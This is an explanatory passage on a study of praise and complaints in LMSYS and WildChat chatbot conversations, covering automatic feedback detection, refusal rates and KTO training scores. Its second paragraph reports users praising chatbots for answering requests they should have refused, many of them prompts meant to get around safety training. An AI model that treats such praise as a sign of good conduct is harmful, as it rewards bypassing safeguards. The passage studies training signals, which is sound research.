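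Written feedback can be hard to detect. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for praise and complaints in users' follow-up messages. The conversations came from two public collections: LMSYS, from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, from a free chatbot service that people used for everyday tasks. On conversations that the researchers had annotated in full, the model found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It made these errors when reading reactions that had already happened, which should be easier than predicting them.

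Praise could also mislead when it was identified correctly. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, these prompts were also the lowest in quality, because many came from people trying to get around safety training. In WildChat, they were the highest in quality, possibly because users were praising good answers to demanding questions. Praise can therefore be a reasonable outcome measure on one service and a bad one on another.

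Refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, and made up under 3% of replies. This is compatible with Meta's finding, since users can withhold a heart without complaining.

Liu and colleagues used KTO as a baseline, treating praised replies as desirable and criticised ones as undesirable. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench and on WildBench, a harder set of real users' questions:

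| Model and test | Before | KTO on LMSYS | KTO on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

KTO did not help Vicuna and lowered its WildBench scores. Mistral started with much lower scores and improved, especially with WildChat data. GPT models wrote the WildChat replies, so Mistral may have improved mainly by imitating better replies, whether or not the feedback was useful.

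The researchers also trained the models to imitate new replies written by GPT-4o-mini. If complaints mark a model's weak points, training on new replies to the criticised prompts should have helped more than training on new replies to random ones, but on WildBench it never did. Telling GPT-4o-mini what the user had complained about usually raised MT-Bench scores but lowered every WildBench score.

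These scores can't show how much damage each fault caused, because misread messages and praise for bad replies both affected the same labels. Training with KTO once on the automatic labels and once on hand-checked labels for the same conversations would show how much of the damage came from misreading.
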